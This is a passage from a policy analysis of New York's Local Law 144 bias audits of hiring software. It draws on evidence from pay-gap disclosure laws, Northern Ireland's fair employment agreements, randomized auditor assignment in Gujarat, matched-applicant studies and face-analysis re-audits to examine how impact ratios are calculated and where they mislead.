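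The score had several weaknesses. The average firm already scored 82.4 in the first year, so only a minority risked the penalty. The formula also treated any gap under 5 percent as zero, so a firm that paid women 4 percent less than men in every group would receive all 40 points for equal pay. About a quarter of firms did not report a score for 2020, and another quarter said they could not calculate one, usually because too few of their employees fell into groups with at least three men and three women. The firms that reported were no more equal than the rest.

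Vorster's 2025 student paper, by contrast, compared workers at firms on either side of the 50-employee cutoff and found that women's hourly wages rose 3.7 percentage points relative to men's, mostly because men's wages fell. She also found that firms raised their scores to avoid the fine, but higher scores are weak evidence either way, since each firm calculates its own. Breda and colleagues' null result is more convincing for the first years because their data cover every private-sector employee and let them track each firm. The law may have had more effect later.

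Degardin and Piel (2025), in *France*, put the average score for 2024 at 88.4, while women working full time earned 14 percent less than men. That contrast makes the score look worse than it is. Breda and colleagues point out that the gap inside a firm averages only about 5 percent, and that much of the national gap exists because men and women work at different firms. A single firm's score can't measure the part of the gap that arises between firms.

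Under a 2018 Portuguese law, the government calculates gender pay gaps from data that larger firms submit, and a firm whose gap exceeds 5 percent must justify it or plan to remove it. According to Sousa Pereira, after the law far more women had slower wage growth than faster growth. A firm can therefore meet a limit on its pay gap in ways that leave women worse off.

### Adjusting the figures

Breda and colleagues also recalculated the French firms' scores from payroll records. On the pay-gap part of the index, firms gave themselves an average of 35.1 points out of 40 for 2020, while the recalculated average was 31.6. The firms' reports and the payroll records matched on the number of women among the ten highest earners. That number is a simple count, but the pay-gap formula lets firms choose how to group jobs, and some groupings can produce a smaller gap. Some of the difference may come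 from honest errors or from limits in the payroll data.

A small cluster of firms also scored exactly 75 points, the lowest score that avoids a penalty. This suggests that some firms raised their scores by a point or two to reach the threshold, but Breda and colleagues do not consider it proof of manipulation. Any manipulation was marginal, since most firms scored well above 75.

Britain sets no threshold for pay gaps, but some firms adjusted their figures anyway. Bailey, Glaeser and colleagues (2022), in *Misreporting of Mandatory ESG Disclosures*, found that 4.8 percent of British pay gap reports contained figures that could not all be true. For example, suppose a firm has 100 men and 100 women. It reports 30 women and 20 men in each of the two lower quarters of its pay scale, and 20 women and 30 men in each of the two upper quarters. Its median woman is then in the lower half and its median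 man in the upper half. If the firm also reports that the median woman earns more than the median man, it has made a mistake or lied.

Many firms reported a gap of exactly 0.0 percent, which sloppiness would not explain, though it would explain impossible figures. In a firm of several hundred people, ordinary hiring and raises make a perfect zero unlikely. Bailey and colleagues estimate that a third to a half of the firms that reported no gap in average pay were misreporting. Firms also tended to correct impossible figures only when the figures made them look bad.

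The regulator could have found the impossible reports using only published numbers and a simple spreadsheet, but it concentrated on whether firms reported on time. Of the 51 enforcement actions on its website in June 2021, 50 were for late reports. Firms that paid for an outside audit of their social-responsibility reporting made fewer impossible disclosures, but they were as likely as other firms to report perfect balance.

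### Negotiated agreements in Northern Ireland

Northern Ireland's fair employment law concerns who gets hired, so it is more relevant to hiring software than the pay laws are. Catholics there had been two to three times as likely as Protestants to be unemployed, and the two groups often worked for different firms. An act of 1976 relied on complaints, investigations and a declaration of principle, according to Fitzpatrick (2014), an official at the region's Equality Commission. In 1989, Parliament added monitoring duties. Employers, now including private firms with more than ten full-time employees, must register with the commission and report the religious background of their workforce every year. They must also monitor applicants, which provides data needed to calculate a selection rate. Legal Island's *Fair employment monitoring* explains that each employer must formally review, at least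 once every three years, whether both communities have "fair participation".

The commission publishes the yearly figures under each employer's name. It also uses them to choose which firms to investigate and to negotiate agreements with firms where one community is underrepresented. The agreements typically required employers to advertise jobs openly instead of recruiting by word of mouth, to welcome applicants from the underrepresented community in their advertisements, and to set numerical goals with a timetable. The law did not allow quotas. About two-thirds of the agreements were voluntary, and the commission turned to legally binding ones when it could not get a satisfactory voluntary agreement.

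Three studies compared employers with and without agreements. *Legal regulation of affirmative action in northern Ireland* covered 1990 to 2000 and found significant change at firms with agreements. *Affirmative Action without Quotas in Northern Ireland* (McCrudden, Muttarak and colleagues) extended the data to 2005 and found that voluntary agreements raised the underrepresented group's share of all jobs and of professional and managerial jobs, whether Catholic or Protestant. Their non-technical account shows which effects were statistically significant, but not how large they were. *Does affirmative action work?* (Muttarak, Hamill and colleagues, 2013) confirmed that underrepresented groups gained more at firms with agreements, but found that this success was limited to certain industries and medium-sized employers.

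Legally binding agreements had no significant effect. McCrudden and colleagues think this is because the commission had to force these firms to sign, and managers carry out a plan properly only if senior people believe in it. That may be right, but the firms that refused to cooperate were also the most likely to make slow progress under any agreement. Likewise, firms that signed voluntarily might have improved somewhat without signing. Conciliation agreements in the US contractor program did not predict progress either, though hiring goals did.

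The threat of a binding agreement may have made it easier to get voluntary ones. Firms with no agreement also became more mixed. In 1990 most were heavily Catholic or heavily Protestant, and by 2005 far fewer were. McCrudden and colleagues attribute this to the program's influence on other employers. The evidence for that is weaker, because the law applied throughout the region, leaving no similar place without it for comparison. Northern Ireland also became much more peaceful over those fifteen years, which probably made Catholics and Protestants more willing to work together.

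To explain what had made the difference inside firms, the researchers pointed first to more professional personnel management, especially having an employee responsible for following the commission's guidelines. This matches the US finding that diversity programs work better when someone has the job of checking on them.

### What this implies for a published impact ratio

| Law | What the firm calculates | Who sees it | Threshold or duty to respond | Estimated effect |
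|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain, 2018 | Overall pay gap | The public, on one government site | None | Gap 19% smaller, because men's pay grew more slowly |
| Denmark, 2006 | Pay by sex | Employees' representatives | None | Gap 13% smaller, mainly for the same reason |
| Austria, 2011 | Pay by sex | Employees | None | None |
| Switzerland, 2006 | Unexplained pay gap | The firm, and inspectors if they check | 5% limit for public contractors | Unexplained gap 3.5 points smaller |
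| France, 2019 | Score out of 100 | The public, on one government site | Fine possible below 75 | None in the first years |
| Northern Ireland, 1990 | Religious makeup of the workforce | The regulator and the public | Regular reviews, and agreements where needed | Larger gains at firms with agreements |

No single feature separates the laws that worked from those that did not. Britain and France both put their figures on one public site, and Denmark and Austria both kept theirs inside the firm, yet in each pair only one law had a clear effect. A threshold had no effect in France, where nearly every employer passed. The clearest evidence of a change in who holds the jobs comes from Northern Ireland, where a regulator read the figures and then asked particular employers to act on them. Thresholds can also make employers responsible for following up. The OECD notes that France and Portugal require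 a closer audit only when the gap exceeds a set level, and that follow-up duties shift the work of finding and fixing inequalities from employees to employers.

New York's impact ratio uses a common formula, as Britain's pay gap figures do, but New York's law lacks most of the other features that helped in Britain. Each employer posts its own summary, so anyone who wants to rank employers must first find the summaries one by one. Even then, a reader can learn little about which employer is fairer by comparing a ratio of 0.7 for one firm's résumé screener with 0.9 for another's video interview. The British law closed less than a fifth of the pay gap even with a central list and yearly press coverage. New York has neither, so the most likely result is a small improvement at a few well-known companies and none at the rest.

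The absence of a legal threshold will not prevent gaming. British firms reported pay gaps of exactly zero because zero was the obvious target. The obvious target for an impact ratio is 0.8, from the four-fifths rule, even if the EEOC withdraws its guidelines. If firms or vendors are adjusting their figures, published ratios should cluster just above 0.8. Auditors can choose which period's data to use and how to treat very small groups, which leaves as much room for adjustment as the French job categories did.

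Employers could also improve the ratio as British firms reduced the pay gap, by holding back the group that was ahead. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and a tool passes 50 men and 30 women, for a ratio of 0.6. If the vendor changes the tool to pass 37 men and the same 30 women, the ratio rises to 0.81, although no more women pass. This does more for women in hiring than in pay, because the number of jobs is usually fixed. If the employer fills ten jobs at random from those who pass, women can expect about 3.8 of them before the change and 4.5 after it.

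A law could require employers to respond to a low impact ratio without requiring them to change the tool. In Northern Ireland the agreements mostly changed where firms advertised and how they recruited, and McCrudden and colleagues concluded that this could do more than reforms aimed at bias in the selection itself. Similarly, an employer with a ratio of 0.6 could have to explain the cause, check whether the job needs what the tool measures, or recruit more widely, none of which Local Law 144 requires.

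## Who carries out the audit

An audit law also depends on who calculates the impact ratio, because a duty to explain a ratio of 0.6 is useless if the auditor reports it as 0.85. OFCCP's inspectors worked for an agency that could punish a firm, while in New York the employer or vendor hires the auditor. Researchers and campaigners also test employers and software without permission, but they can see only what is visible from outside.

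| Who examines | Who chooses them | Who pays | What they see | What they can compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OFCCP inspector, until 2025 | The agency | Taxpayers | Personnel records, plans and workforce figures | Records, and through settlements or hearings, new practices and back pay |
| Auditor under Local Law 144 | The employer or vendor | The employer or vendor | The data that the employer and vendor hand over | Nothing |
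| Pollution auditor in the Gujarat experiment | A random draw | A central pool | Their own measurements at the plant | Nothing directly, but a regulator can close the plant |
| Outside tester | Themselves | Usually research or campaign funders | How the employer or software responds | Nothing, unless an agency takes up the findings |

### The pollution experiment in Gujarat

The clearest test of how incentives affect auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the plant's air and water, and report to the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit a plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for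 a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently skipped some of the samples.

For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to try a different audit system for two years. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions, most of them textile factories. They randomly assigned 233 to the new system and left 240 under the old one.

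Under the new system, the researchers drew each plant's auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. For each pollutant, the researchers calculated:

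score = (auditor's reading − re-check reading) ÷ standard deviation of re-check readings

They averaged these scores across pollutants. An accurate auditor would score close to zero, and one who hid pollution would score below zero. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. For suspended particles, an air pollutant with a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic meter, auditors had reported 93 percent of plants within the limit. Of their readings, 73 percent fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. In the re-checks, only 19 percent of plants fell in that range and 59 percent exceeded the limit. Across all pollutants, about 56 percent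 of re-checked readings met the standard, compared with about 85 percent in the auditors' reports.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, but auditors still reported 39 percent of particle readings as just under the limit, compared with 14 percent in the re-checks.

Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants under the new system. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

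About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, reports a 28 percent reduction. The reduction came mostly from water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, it fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

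Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This is probably because the dirtiest plants had the most to fear from an honest report. When the regulator's inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its power more than 70 percent of the time. It did so less than 10 percent of the time for readings less than 1.5 times the limit.

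Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL, the regulator's software now picks the auditor, so neither the plant nor an official can influence the choice.

### What may not carry over to discrimination

Duflo and colleagues could check audits against the true figures, which studies of auditors usually can't do. They also assigned plants at random, so the changes they tested probably explain the difference between the two groups. But they tested four changes at once and can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay itself had an effect, but the researchers did not introduce it at random. They argue that the changes depended on one another. Auditors who received more money but faced no checks could keep it without reporting accurately, and auditors who faced checks but still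 depended on plants for work would still benefit from a reputation for leniency.

Pollution is also easier to check than discrimination. A second engineer can take a new sample from the same chimney ten days later. An impact ratio comes from the employer's or vendor's records, so if the file is incomplete, a second auditor who receives it will calculate the same misleading ratio. Re-checking a bias audit would work only if the second auditor could obtain the original applicant data and see how the first auditor had selected from it.

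A more serious difference is that Gujarat had a legal pollution limit and a regulator that punished the worst violations. If New York assigned and paid auditors as Gujarat did, its published ratios would probably become more accurate, but employers could still ignore them. Results from Gujarat's plants suggest that honest reports change behavior mainly when a firm expects consequences. But New York's auditors may have less reason to falsify results, because no ratio counts as a violation under Local Law 144.

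The new system also did not make more plants submit audits. About 70 percent submitted them each year, about the same share as under the old system. Better incentives for auditors would therefore do little about employers that decide New York's law does not cover them.

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors, and that two years may be too short for collusion between re-checkers and auditors to appear. They also think auditors in a concentrated market may guard their reputations more carefully, which could matter in New York, where a few firms do much of the auditing. But they note that even highly concentrated audit markets in the United States have produced unreliable reports when no regulator was watching.

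### Factory inspections

Global brands hire private inspectors to check the foreign factories that make their clothes, toys and electronics. In 2012, inspectors certified working conditions at a factory in Pakistan weeks before a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some trapped behind locked emergency exits.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examines what affects how many violations factory inspectors report. It uses one large auditing company's data on 16,795 inspections of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The violations included child labor, underpayment and blocked exits. The study compares inspections of the same factory, so a factory's permanent characteristics cannot explain the differences in reported violations.

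Inspectors reported an average of 6.5 violations per inspection. They reported 8 percent fewer when the factory or its agent, rather than the brand, paid for the inspection, and 4 percent fewer when the team included someone who had inspected that factory before. All-female teams reported about 5 percent more violations than all-male teams, and mixed teams 7 percent more. Teams also reported 0.14 more violations for each course in auditing skills that their best-trained member had taken. A graduate degree on the team made no measurable difference.

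The study shows who reports more violations, but it can't show who reports accurately because nobody re-inspected these factories. Factories that paid for their inspections might also have had better conditions that year. This is less likely because the auditing company's staff said that brands nearly always decided who paid, and that a factory's record did not drive the decision.

The effect of who pays is much smaller here than the distortion in Gujarat. One likely reason is that the brands usually decided which factories to inspect and the auditing company depended on the brands for business, whereas in Gujarat the plant both chose and paid its auditor.

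An employer that pays for an audit of a vendor's tool is somewhat like a brand that pays to inspect a supplier. But a brand can drop a bad supplier and look responsible, while a New York employer has to publish a bad impact ratio on its own website. A vendor that arranges the audit is more like a factory that pays for its own inspection.

The finding on repeat visits suggests that employers should change auditors periodically, which Local Law 144 does not require. But rotation alone is a weak safeguard, since Gujarat already had a three-year limit on using the same auditor when its auditors were inventing readings.

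### Auditors working under Local Law 144

*Auditing Work* (2024) draws on interviews with auditors and other practitioners between July and December 2023, the first six months of enforcement. The researchers sent 42 invitations and interviewed 16 people. Some auditors who had published reports declined, so the interviews show what problems auditors met but not how common each was. The interviewees also had a commercial interest in stricter audit laws, though several were frank about weaknesses in their own trade.

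One of the auditors' main complaints was poor access to data. Local Law 144 places its duties on the employer, but the vendor often holds the data and has no duty under the law to give it to the auditor. Some vendors did not want to reveal how their systems worked or release sensitive information. Non-disclosure agreements between vendors and employers also blocked access. One auditor described the vendor as "our only adversarial" party and had to be aggressive to get the data.

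Even with access, an auditor has a lot of freedom over which data to use. The same auditor said that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results," and that the city's guidance had almost nothing on how to sample. The auditors said they would never do this. Gujarat's experience is a reason not to rely on such assurances, and New York has no re-checks that would catch an auditor who picked rows this way.

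Many employers also lacked data on applicants' race or sex. City rules prohibit auditors from guessing it, but interviewees said some auditors still inferred it from names. One client with no data on sex had assumed that half of its applicants were women because about half of Americans are. An impact ratio calculated from that assumption does not measure how the tool treats women.

The auditors disagreed about what independence meant. The city's ban on auditors with a material financial interest does not cover the audit fee, which two interviewees thought could compromise independence. Many had audited companies they already worked with. Some also sold advice on reducing bias, while others thought that an auditor who gave advice was no longer independent and refused to call themselves auditors. One auditor argued instead that working closely with clients to improve their data made a better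 audit possible. The researchers also heard that some employers had used another department of their own company for the audit, reasoning that it was independent of the hiring team. One hiring platform had asked for that option during the city's consultation on the rules.

Financial auditing has stricter rules. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars auditors of public companies from selling certain other services to the clients they audit. Two interviewees found that helping companies prepare for bias audits and comply with other AI laws paid better than doing the audits. Short and colleagues cite research showing that private inspectors become more lenient when they can sell a client additional services or when they face more competition.

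Client pressure mostly took the form of reluctance. Clients asked whether an audit was a good use of money. Some supplied little data at first and gave full access only after early results showed a problem. Others insisted that they could not be biased because they did not collect data on race or sex. One auditor said clients reacted to a bad result as if going through the stages of grief, starting with claims that they must have sent the wrong data. None of this is fabrication like that found in Gujarat, but interviews with auditors are a poor way to detect it.

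Some clients did benefit, because the audits gave their staff a single document describing the system and a reason to discuss how the company should use AI. To make the audits more reliable, the researchers recommend standards for auditors, an oversight body similar to the one for US financial auditors, and guaranteed access to data. They do not propose that someone other than the audited company choose the auditor, though Gujarat's results suggest this change is at least as important.

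Federal policy has changed since these interviews. In 2023 an auditor could warn a client that a ratio below 0.8 might draw the EEOC's attention. That warning is less persuasive now that the commission has moved to withdraw its guidelines.

### Matched applications to large employers

Outside testers avoid the conflict of interest because the employer neither chooses nor pays them. In an influential matched-applicant test published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers advertising in Boston and Chicago newspapers, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's *A Discrimination Report Card* (2024). Résumés with distinctively white names, such as Emily and Greg, received 50 percent more callbacks than equivalent résumés with distinctively Black names, such as Lakisha and Jamal. The test measured discrimination across a labor market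 but could not identify which employers were responsible.

For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2021) sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 of the largest US employers, up to 1,000 to each, between October 2019 and April 2021. They assigned the applicants' characteristics at random, gave about half of the applicants distinctively Black names, and recorded whether the employer contacted the applicant within 30 days.

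Kline and colleagues found that a distinctively Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points on average. The gap varied widely between companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. There was no significant average gap between men and women, but that gap varied even more between companies, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. This suggests that some employers favored men and others favored women, which an average would hide.

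The 20 percent of firms with the largest racial gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants. Given their method, about 5 percent of those identifications should be false, or roughly one of the 23.

Identifying single firms takes a very large number of applications. Suppose an employer contacts a quarter of its applicants, and researchers send it 500 applications with Black names and 500 with white names. If the employer treats everyone equally, chance alone will still typically produce a gap of about:

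√(2 × 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 500) = 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points

That is more than the average racial gap in the study, so the researchers could be confident only about firms whose gaps were large or very consistent. *A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2024) named and graded 97 of the employers and reported the uncertainty about each firm alongside its grade.

A matched-applicant test, unlike a bias audit, covers the employer's whole process up to first contact, including any software and the recruiter who reads its scores. It cannot show whether the software or the recruiter caused a gap, and the names used to signal race may also suggest social class.

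Naming the companies had consequences. On May 8, 2024, the Legal Defense Fund (2024), a civil rights law organization, asked the EEOC to investigate two of them, the car dealer AutoNation and the car parts distributor Genuine Parts. That month Kalpana Kotagal, an EEOC commissioner, filed a charge concerning Genuine Parts, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta Fortune 500 firm faces probe into potential racial discrimination* (2026). Federal enforcement rarely begins this way, without a worker's complaint. A shareholder resolution published by ICCR, a coalition of investors, also cited Genuine Parts' grade in asking for workforce data.

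These are reactions by outsiders, and there seems to be no evidence yet that the named companies changed how they hire. Finding out whether they did would take another round of applications. The last applications went out in April 2021, about three years before the public saw the grades.

### Face-analysis software before and after publication

Researchers ran a second test on face-analysis software after *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. *Gender Shades* tested how accurately programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++, identified faces as male or female. The photographs showed members of parliament and were fairly evenly balanced by gender and skin tone. All three programs made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies the paper without company names in December 2017 and published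 it with the names in February 2018.

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the share of faces each program got wrong and the gap, in percentage points, between the groups with the highest and lowest error rates.

| Company | Named in the first study | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
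|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |

All three named companies released new versions within about seven months, and error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Raji and Buolamwini think naming several competitors at once pressured each one, because none wanted to be the only one that had not fixed the problem.

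Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too, which weakens the comparison with the named companies. Still, Amazon's gap in 2018 was about as large as those of IBM and Face++ had been before publication, and it is hard to see why the three named companies would all have improved so much in the same few months without the study.

The re-audit also showed why outside measurement is useful. IBM reported that its new version misclassified 3.5 percent of darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17 percent, largely because IBM counted only the cases where its program was more than 99 percent confident.

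The improvement may have been narrow. *Saving Face* (2020) reports that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest disparities in guessing gender, the task on which outsiders had publicly tested them. The paper suggests that companies may fix only what auditors examine. In 2019 the US standards agency NIST tested 189 face-recognition programs on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the program, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. In hiring, a vendor could bring its ratios for race and sex above 0.8 without fixing problems for older or disabled applicants, because New York's audits do not cover age or disability.

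### Access and legal protection for outsiders

Face-analysis companies sold access to their programs, so researchers could test them as any customer would. Hiring software usually runs behind an employer's application page, and applicants never see their scores. Outsiders can send fictitious applications, but they cannot easily test the tool separately from the people who use it. Most AI audits are internal, as *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) notes, so their results do not always become public.

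Testers also face legal risks. *Auditing Work* cites websites' terms of service, which often forbid fake accounts and automated data collection, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorized access to computers. It recommends that lawmakers state which testing methods are legal.

US courts have reduced the criminal risk for outside researchers who test hiring websites with fictitious profiles. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a case brought by researchers who planned such tests, a federal court in Washington, D.C., concluded that violating a website's terms of service does not by itself break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court also read the act narrowly. A company can still close a tester's accounts or sue for breach of contract, and neither ruling gives outsiders a right to see a tool's data.

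The European Union has gone further for large online platforms. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator have been able to request internal data from these platforms under the Digital Services Act to study risks that include discrimination. LinkedIn is covered, so researchers could in principle study how it recommends jobs and candidates. The right does not extend to the screening software that individual employers buy, which New York's law regulates.

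## What a bias audit measures and what it misses

An honest auditor with full access to the data can still produce a misleading bias audit, because the calculation New York prescribes covers only a small part of hiring. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the method with worked examples.

### The calculation step by step

The auditor starts with historical data, meaning records of how the tool assessed real applicants. Employers that use the same tool can pool their records, but an employer may rely on a pooled audit only if it gave the auditor its own records or has never used the tool. If there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data, meaning any other data. The published summary must then explain why the auditor used test data and how the auditor obtained it.

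The rule prioritizes historical data, so *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) goes too far in saying that companies could use any dataset. But the rule doesn't limit the age or source of the records, and the paper sensibly recommends using only the last 12 months of hiring relevant to New York. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) adds that the rule does not specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole decision process around it. Auditors can also construct test data in several ways, with very different results.

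The auditor next sorts applicants by the categories on the EEO-1 report: two sexes, seven racial and ethnic groups, and the 14 combinations of the two. This gives 23 impact ratios for one tool. The city's rule defines its categories as the ones employers must report on that form. They may soon need a new legal basis, because the EEOC voted on December 8, 2026 to end the report, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026).

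If the tool selects or classifies people, the auditor calculates impact ratios separately within each of these three sets. In the city's example, a tool selects 215 of 412 white men (52.2 percent) and 95 of 226 Black men (42.0 percent), so the ratio for Black men is 0.81.

The auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. The city's example has 2,571 applicants in its combined categories, so the limit is about 51 people, and three of the 14 combined groups fall below it. One of them is Native American women. The tool selected 7 of 17, which gives a ratio of 0.79, the only one below 0.8 in the example. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* objects that such exclusions omit the groups most vulnerable to bias. But the summary must still give the excluded group's numbers and selection rate, so a reader can work out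 the ratio. If the tool had selected one more of the 17 women, their ratio would have been 0.90, so the ratio is weak evidence about the tool.

If the tool gives scores, the auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of the group that scored above the median for all applicants. The impact ratio then uses the scoring rate in place of the selection rate.

### What a contractor reviewer also looked at

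OFCCP's reviewers used the four-fifths ratio too, but in a full review it was only one of the things they examined.

| Part of hiring | Contractor reviewer | Bias auditor in New York |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | How the firm found its applicants | Nothing, because the data start with people the tool assessed |
| Available workers | The firm's workforce compared with the qualified people it could have hired | Nothing |
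| Stages of hiring | The firm's hiring and promotion practices as a whole | One tool |
| Goals | The firm's progress toward the goals in its own plan | None, because the law sets no minimum ratio |

Suppose women are 18 percent of the engineers a firm could hire, but the firm finds most applicants through its mostly male staff. It gets 950 applications from men and 50 from women. Its software passes 20 percent of each group, which is 190 men and 10 women, so the impact ratio is a perfect 1.0. A reviewer checking a contractor's equal-opportunity compliance would have seen that women were 5 percent of applicants but 18 percent of available engineers, and would have asked about recruitment.

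An audit of one stage can also miss a gap that builds up over several. Suppose a firm uses a résumé screener, a recorded video interview, a phone call and a final interview, and women pass each stage at 0.85 times the rate of men. Every stage meets the four-fifths rule, but women get offers at about half the rate of men (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.52). If software ran the first two stages, each tool could be audited separately and meet the rule.

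The narrower calculation is easier to check because two auditors with the same records should get the same ratio, while availability was an estimate that a firm could dispute.

### The trouble with the median

A scoring tool does not need a pass mark, so the city had to choose a score at which to compare groups. It chose the median, but many employers advance far fewer than half of their applicants.

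Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a job, and 260 men and 240 women score above the median. Their scoring rates are 52 and 48 percent, so the published ratio for women is 0.48 ÷ 0.52 = 0.92. The employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers, who are 70 men and 30 women. Their selection rates are 14 and 6 percent, so the ratio for women is 0.06 ÷ 0.14 = 0.43. The audit follows the rule, but women are less than half as likely as men to get an interview.

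A difference this large requires an unusual pattern of scores. If both groups' scores followed the same bell curve, with the women's curve slightly lower, the top 100 would include about 46 women and the ratio would be roughly 0.85. For the ratio to fall to 0.43, the curves must also differ in shape. *Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023), written by researchers at the audit firm Holistic AI, discusses groups with the same average score, 50, but different spreads. If the standard deviations are 8 and 12, half of each group scores above 50 and the median ratio is 1.0. But only 0.6 percent of the first group scores above 70, compared with 4.8 percent of the second, a ratio of 0.13.

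Filippi and colleagues also tested the median on real data from a recruitment company, which had trained ten models to score candidates from 0 to 100 and passed those who reached 50. They had scores for 77,460 candidates and compared groups by sex and by ethnicity for each model, making 20 comparisons. In four of these, the ratio at the median and the ratio at the company's cutoff fell on opposite sides of 0.8 for at least one group.

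| Model | Group | Ratio at the median | Ratio at the company's cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor 1 | Black candidates | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Predictor 2 | Asian candidates | 0.80 (just under) | 0.91 |
| Predictor 3 | Two or more races | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Predictor 5 | Two or more races | 0.88 | 0.78 |

The first difference is trivial, and in the second the median would have raised a false alarm. The median therefore missed a clear gap in only two of 20 comparisons, but this company's cutoff was in the middle of the scale. An employer that takes only the top tenth has a cutoff further from the median, and so has more reason to distrust the median.

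The city's first draft of the rule was worse. It divided each group's average score by the highest group's average, and that ratio stayed above 0.8 for every group in all four cases. *Bias audit laws* (Hilliard, Gulley and colleagues, 2024), also from Holistic AI, reports that the city switched to the median after critics objected that an average can hide bias when scores cluster at both ends of the scale.

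### Applicants of unknown race or sex

Applicants usually don't have to state their race or sex, and the rule excludes those who don't from every rate and ratio. The summary must give their number. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, a team from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and several universities, worked out how much these missing people could matter. If *x* applicants are of unknown group, a group's true selection rate lies between two limits:

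selected ÷ (applied + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) ÷ (applied + x)

Both limits assume that all the unknown applicants belong to the group. The lower limit assumes that the tool rejected them all, and the upper limit assumes that it selected them all. Dividing each limit by the highest group's selection rate gives the range for the impact ratio.

Suppose 200 applicants say they are Hispanic and the tool selects 100 of them, or 50 percent. The most selected group has a rate of 55 percent, so the published ratio is 0.91. Another 100 applicants did not state their ethnicity. The lower limit assumes that all 100 are Hispanic and none were selected, which gives a Hispanic selection rate of 100 ÷ 300 = 33.3 percent and a ratio of 0.61. The upper limit assumes that all 100 are Hispanic and all were selected, which gives a rate of 200 ÷ 300 = 66.7 percent and a ratio of 1.21. Hispanic applicants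 would then be the most selected group.

The employer could narrow this range without asking anyone's ethnicity because it knows what the tool decided about each of the 100. If the tool selected 50 and rejected 50, the worst case is that everyone it rejected was Hispanic and no one it selected was. The Hispanic rate would then be 100 ÷ 250 = 40 percent, and the ratio 0.73. The best case is the reverse, which would give a ratio of 1.09. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors publish selection rates for people whose group is unknown, which Local Law 144 does not require.

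### What the first 116 audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, since one report can cover several tools or jobs. Holistic AI (20 percent), DCI Consulting Group (20 percent) and BABL AI (16 percent) produced more than half of the reports.

In 53 percent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of the low ratios involved race or the combination of race and sex, not sex alone. In 41 percent of the sets of results with a low ratio, a nonwhite group's rate was less than four-fifths of a white group's rate. The other 59 percent showed no clear pattern.

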